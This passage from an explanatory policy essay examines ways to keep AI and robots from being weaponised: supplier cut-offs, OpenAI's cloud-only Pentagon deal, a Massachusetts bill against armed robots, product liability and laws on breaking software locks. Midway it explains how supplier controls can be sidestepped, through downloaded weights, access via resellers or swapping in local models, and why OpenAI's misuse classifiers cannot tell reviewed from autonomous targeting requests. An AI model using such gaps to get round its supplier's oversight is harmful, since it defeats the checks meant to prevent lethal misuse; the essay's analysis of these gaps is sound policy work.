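Cutting off the engineer's access worked without touching the machine because part of the controller ran on OpenAI's computers. The mount relied on the service to interpret every command, so without it the mount could no longer respond to speech. The engineer kept the rifle, the motors and any code that ran on his own equipment. He could replace the service with a speech model that runs on a home computer, which no supplier could switch off.

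The cut-off also depended on who the customer was. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with two defence companies on voice control for military drone swarms. Its technology would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, much as it had for the rifle mount, but would not be used to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or authorise targets.

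Shoker notes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the trial used OpenAI's open-source models. OpenAI said this use still had to comply with its policies. But a company can't withdraw access to weights that a customer has already downloaded, so it can enforce its policies on their use only through the law or its relationship with the customer.

A supplier's restrictions may also not apply when a customer gets the service through another company. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use, and Microsoft's version of the service was not subject to the same policies.

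Robot makers could keep a remote connection to their hardware for the same purpose, but it would be risky. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites security researchers who found an undocumented remote-access service on Unitree robots and identified 1,900 connected machines. Apparently, anyone with the right key could watch a robot's video or get into its system. Unitree might be able to use such a connection to disable an armed robot, though whoever armed it could prevent this by disconnecting it from the internet. A hacker could also use the connection to take over an unarmed robot.

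### Keeping the model in the cloud

OpenAI makes a more ambitious claim for remote control in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its account of a deal with the Pentagon for classified work. The company argues that the way it supplies its models enforces one of its "red lines", a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs its AI model on an "edge device", meaning a computer in or near the weapon, because an enemy could cut its connection to a distant data centre.
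2. The agreement covers only models that run in the cloud, on data-centre computers.
3. The models therefore cannot power a fully autonomous weapon.

OpenAI also keeps control of its safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and involves its own security-cleared staff. It says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

Cloud-only supply does solve one problem. Officers who never receive the weights cannot retrain them to remove a refusal.

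The first step of the argument is much weaker. Anthropic had rejected a similar arrangement hours before OpenAI accepted one, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes The Atlantic's description of the line between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can share a network that includes data centres, and an army will want to keep them connected to the best models. A cloud model could choose the targets while a small program on the drone handles the final approach. OpenAI's first step may hold for the last seconds of an attack, but not for the earlier decisions.

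The classifiers have a similar gap. They could not confirm that a person had reviewed a decision to attack, according to a source who spoke to The Verge. A request for the model to rank the vehicles in an aerial photograph by military importance looks the same whether an officer will check the answer or a drone will act on it at once. Like the training robot's monitor, OpenAI's cannot tell two uses apart when its inputs are the same for both.

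The contract's wording is also open to dispute. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Transformer points out that the Pentagon's policy does not prohibit autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons and calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". By July 2026, the Pentagon was rewriting that policy.

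OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. In the passage it published, though, the dated reference to the policy is in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control has no date. The rest of the contract might settle the matter, but it was still unpublished in March 2026, according to the University of Oxford (2026). The Intercept (2026) also objected that OpenAI offered no proof that its red lines would hold.

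Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, expects the company to accept the use of its models in an autonomous weapon and to look for an exception that covers their role. This is consistent with OpenAI's later principles, which said in July 2026 that it would not support decisions over the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". That wording could permit a weapon that selects targets within limits a person has set.

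Terminating the contract would also be much harder than cutting off STS 3D, which had no obvious way to retaliate. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose", Trump administration officials called the company a national security risk. A supplier that expects the same treatment has a strong reason to interpret its own red lines loosely.

### Bans on arming robots

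Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that governments would have to legislate where engineering could not guarantee security. The printer laws in New York and California require a lock in the machine. A Massachusetts bill, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), would instead punish anyone who arms a robot.

The bill would make it a crime to manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot or drone "equipped or mounted with a weapon". A knowing first offence would carry 18 months to five years in custody, and a fourth would carry 10 to 15 years. A separate offence would cover using any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain someone.

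The rule depends on the payload, which the training robot's program failed to check. A robot with a light-emitting mock gun would probably be legal, but anyone who knowingly replaced the mock gun with a real one would commit a crime at that moment, before the robot fired.

The definition of a weapon covers only devices "designed to" threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure people, including flamethrowers and explosives. A kitchen knife in a robot's gripper probably falls outside it because the knife's maker designed it to cut food. The separate offence would still apply if someone used the robot to threaten a person with the knife.

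The bill exempts the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence companies working under contract, so it would not apply to the training robot if the school belonged to the Department or the Guard. Companies could get waivers to develop technology that detects or prevents the arming of robots. Police could use armed robots against explosives, and to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They could also train to destroy property, but an apparent drafting error leaves out training for use against explosives.

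Boston Dynamics says that it, the ACLU of Massachusetts and two robotics associations support the bill. The bill was still before the Senate's budget committee on 16 April 2026, according to Massachusetts Legislature records. Congress has already enacted a narrower rule, in force since 2018, that forbids anyone to operate a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without the Federal Aviation Administration's permission. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000.

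A ban of this kind should deter hobbyists who post videos of armed robots, since the video is evidence of the crime. It should also deter companies that sell armed robots openly. The House committee's letter mentions the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower, among products that American firms have based on Unitree's machines. There are no results from Massachusetts yet to confirm either effect. A ban is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder, who would already face a more serious charge.

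The bill would not deter states, because it exempts their armed forces. Transformer reports that 130 countries have indicated support for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but Russia, Israel and the United States have not. In 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the strictest limits that one senator proposed for the annual defence bill. The committee's version directed the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping commanders responsible for the use of force.

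### Liability for the person who makes the change

The Massachusetts bill would also let anyone harmed by a violation sue for damages and recover legal fees. Under the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, a business counts as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market or into service. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that bolted weapons onto another company's robots could therefore not shift all the liability to the original maker.

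Whether the threat of a lawsuit deters anyone depends on how much they can lose. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a modified robot injures someone and the victim wins $5 million in court. The modifier's expected cost is $5,000 per robot, more than three times the $1,600 starting price of a Unitree Go2. A company with insurance or large assets has to take this seriously. A person with $20,000 in savings cannot pay more than that, so his expected cost is only $20.

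The figures for p and L are invented, but the difference is real. Liability mainly affects solvent companies that expect to stay in business, and has little effect on individuals with little money. For liability to apply, somebody must also trace the modification, which would be difficult if the robot had passed through several resellers. States often have legal immunity for what their armed forces do in war.

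Liability has an advantage over a list of banned weapons because it applies to any change that makes a machine dangerous, including a narrow edge fitted to a factory arm. It also gives the person who fits a new tool a reason to repeat the safety check.

### Bans on breaking software locks

A law can also forbid breaking the lock itself. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, which can include a machine's software. Congress wrote it mainly to prevent piracy, so it applies equally to locks that prevent injury and locks on printer cartridges.

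The law's breadth hinders repair. A farmer may have to bypass a lock to fix his own tractor, and an independent shop may have to defeat parts pairing to fit a working part. The government considers exemptions every three years, and these now cover many kinds of repair. But they generally do not let anyone sell the tools needed to bypass the locks, so an owner may be allowed to bypass a lock but have no practical way to do it.

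In 2001, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music-protection technology after the recording industry threatened legal action, though they presented it later that year. An exemption in copyright law now protects much good-faith security research. Such research matters for safety as well as copyright. The researchers who broke certified payment terminals, for example, found faults that the certifiers had missed and that criminals could have found and kept secret.

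A ban on breaking software locks probably discourages companies from openly selling unlocking services in countries that enforce it. It has much less effect on owners who break the locks at home, because they are unlikely to get caught. It was also unlikely to stop the Russian volunteers who modified DJI drones, since they were supplying their own country's army.

A ban on breaking software locks also does not cover the swapped gun, because the person who changes the guns does not break any lock. Britain's offence of possessing equipment to convert imitation firearms suggests a better rule, since it depends on what the person intends to do. A similar offence for robots could apply to anyone who alters a machine in order to injure people, whether by editing the program or replacing the payload. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which is harder than proving that someone broke a lock,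 but farmers and researchers would have much less to fear.
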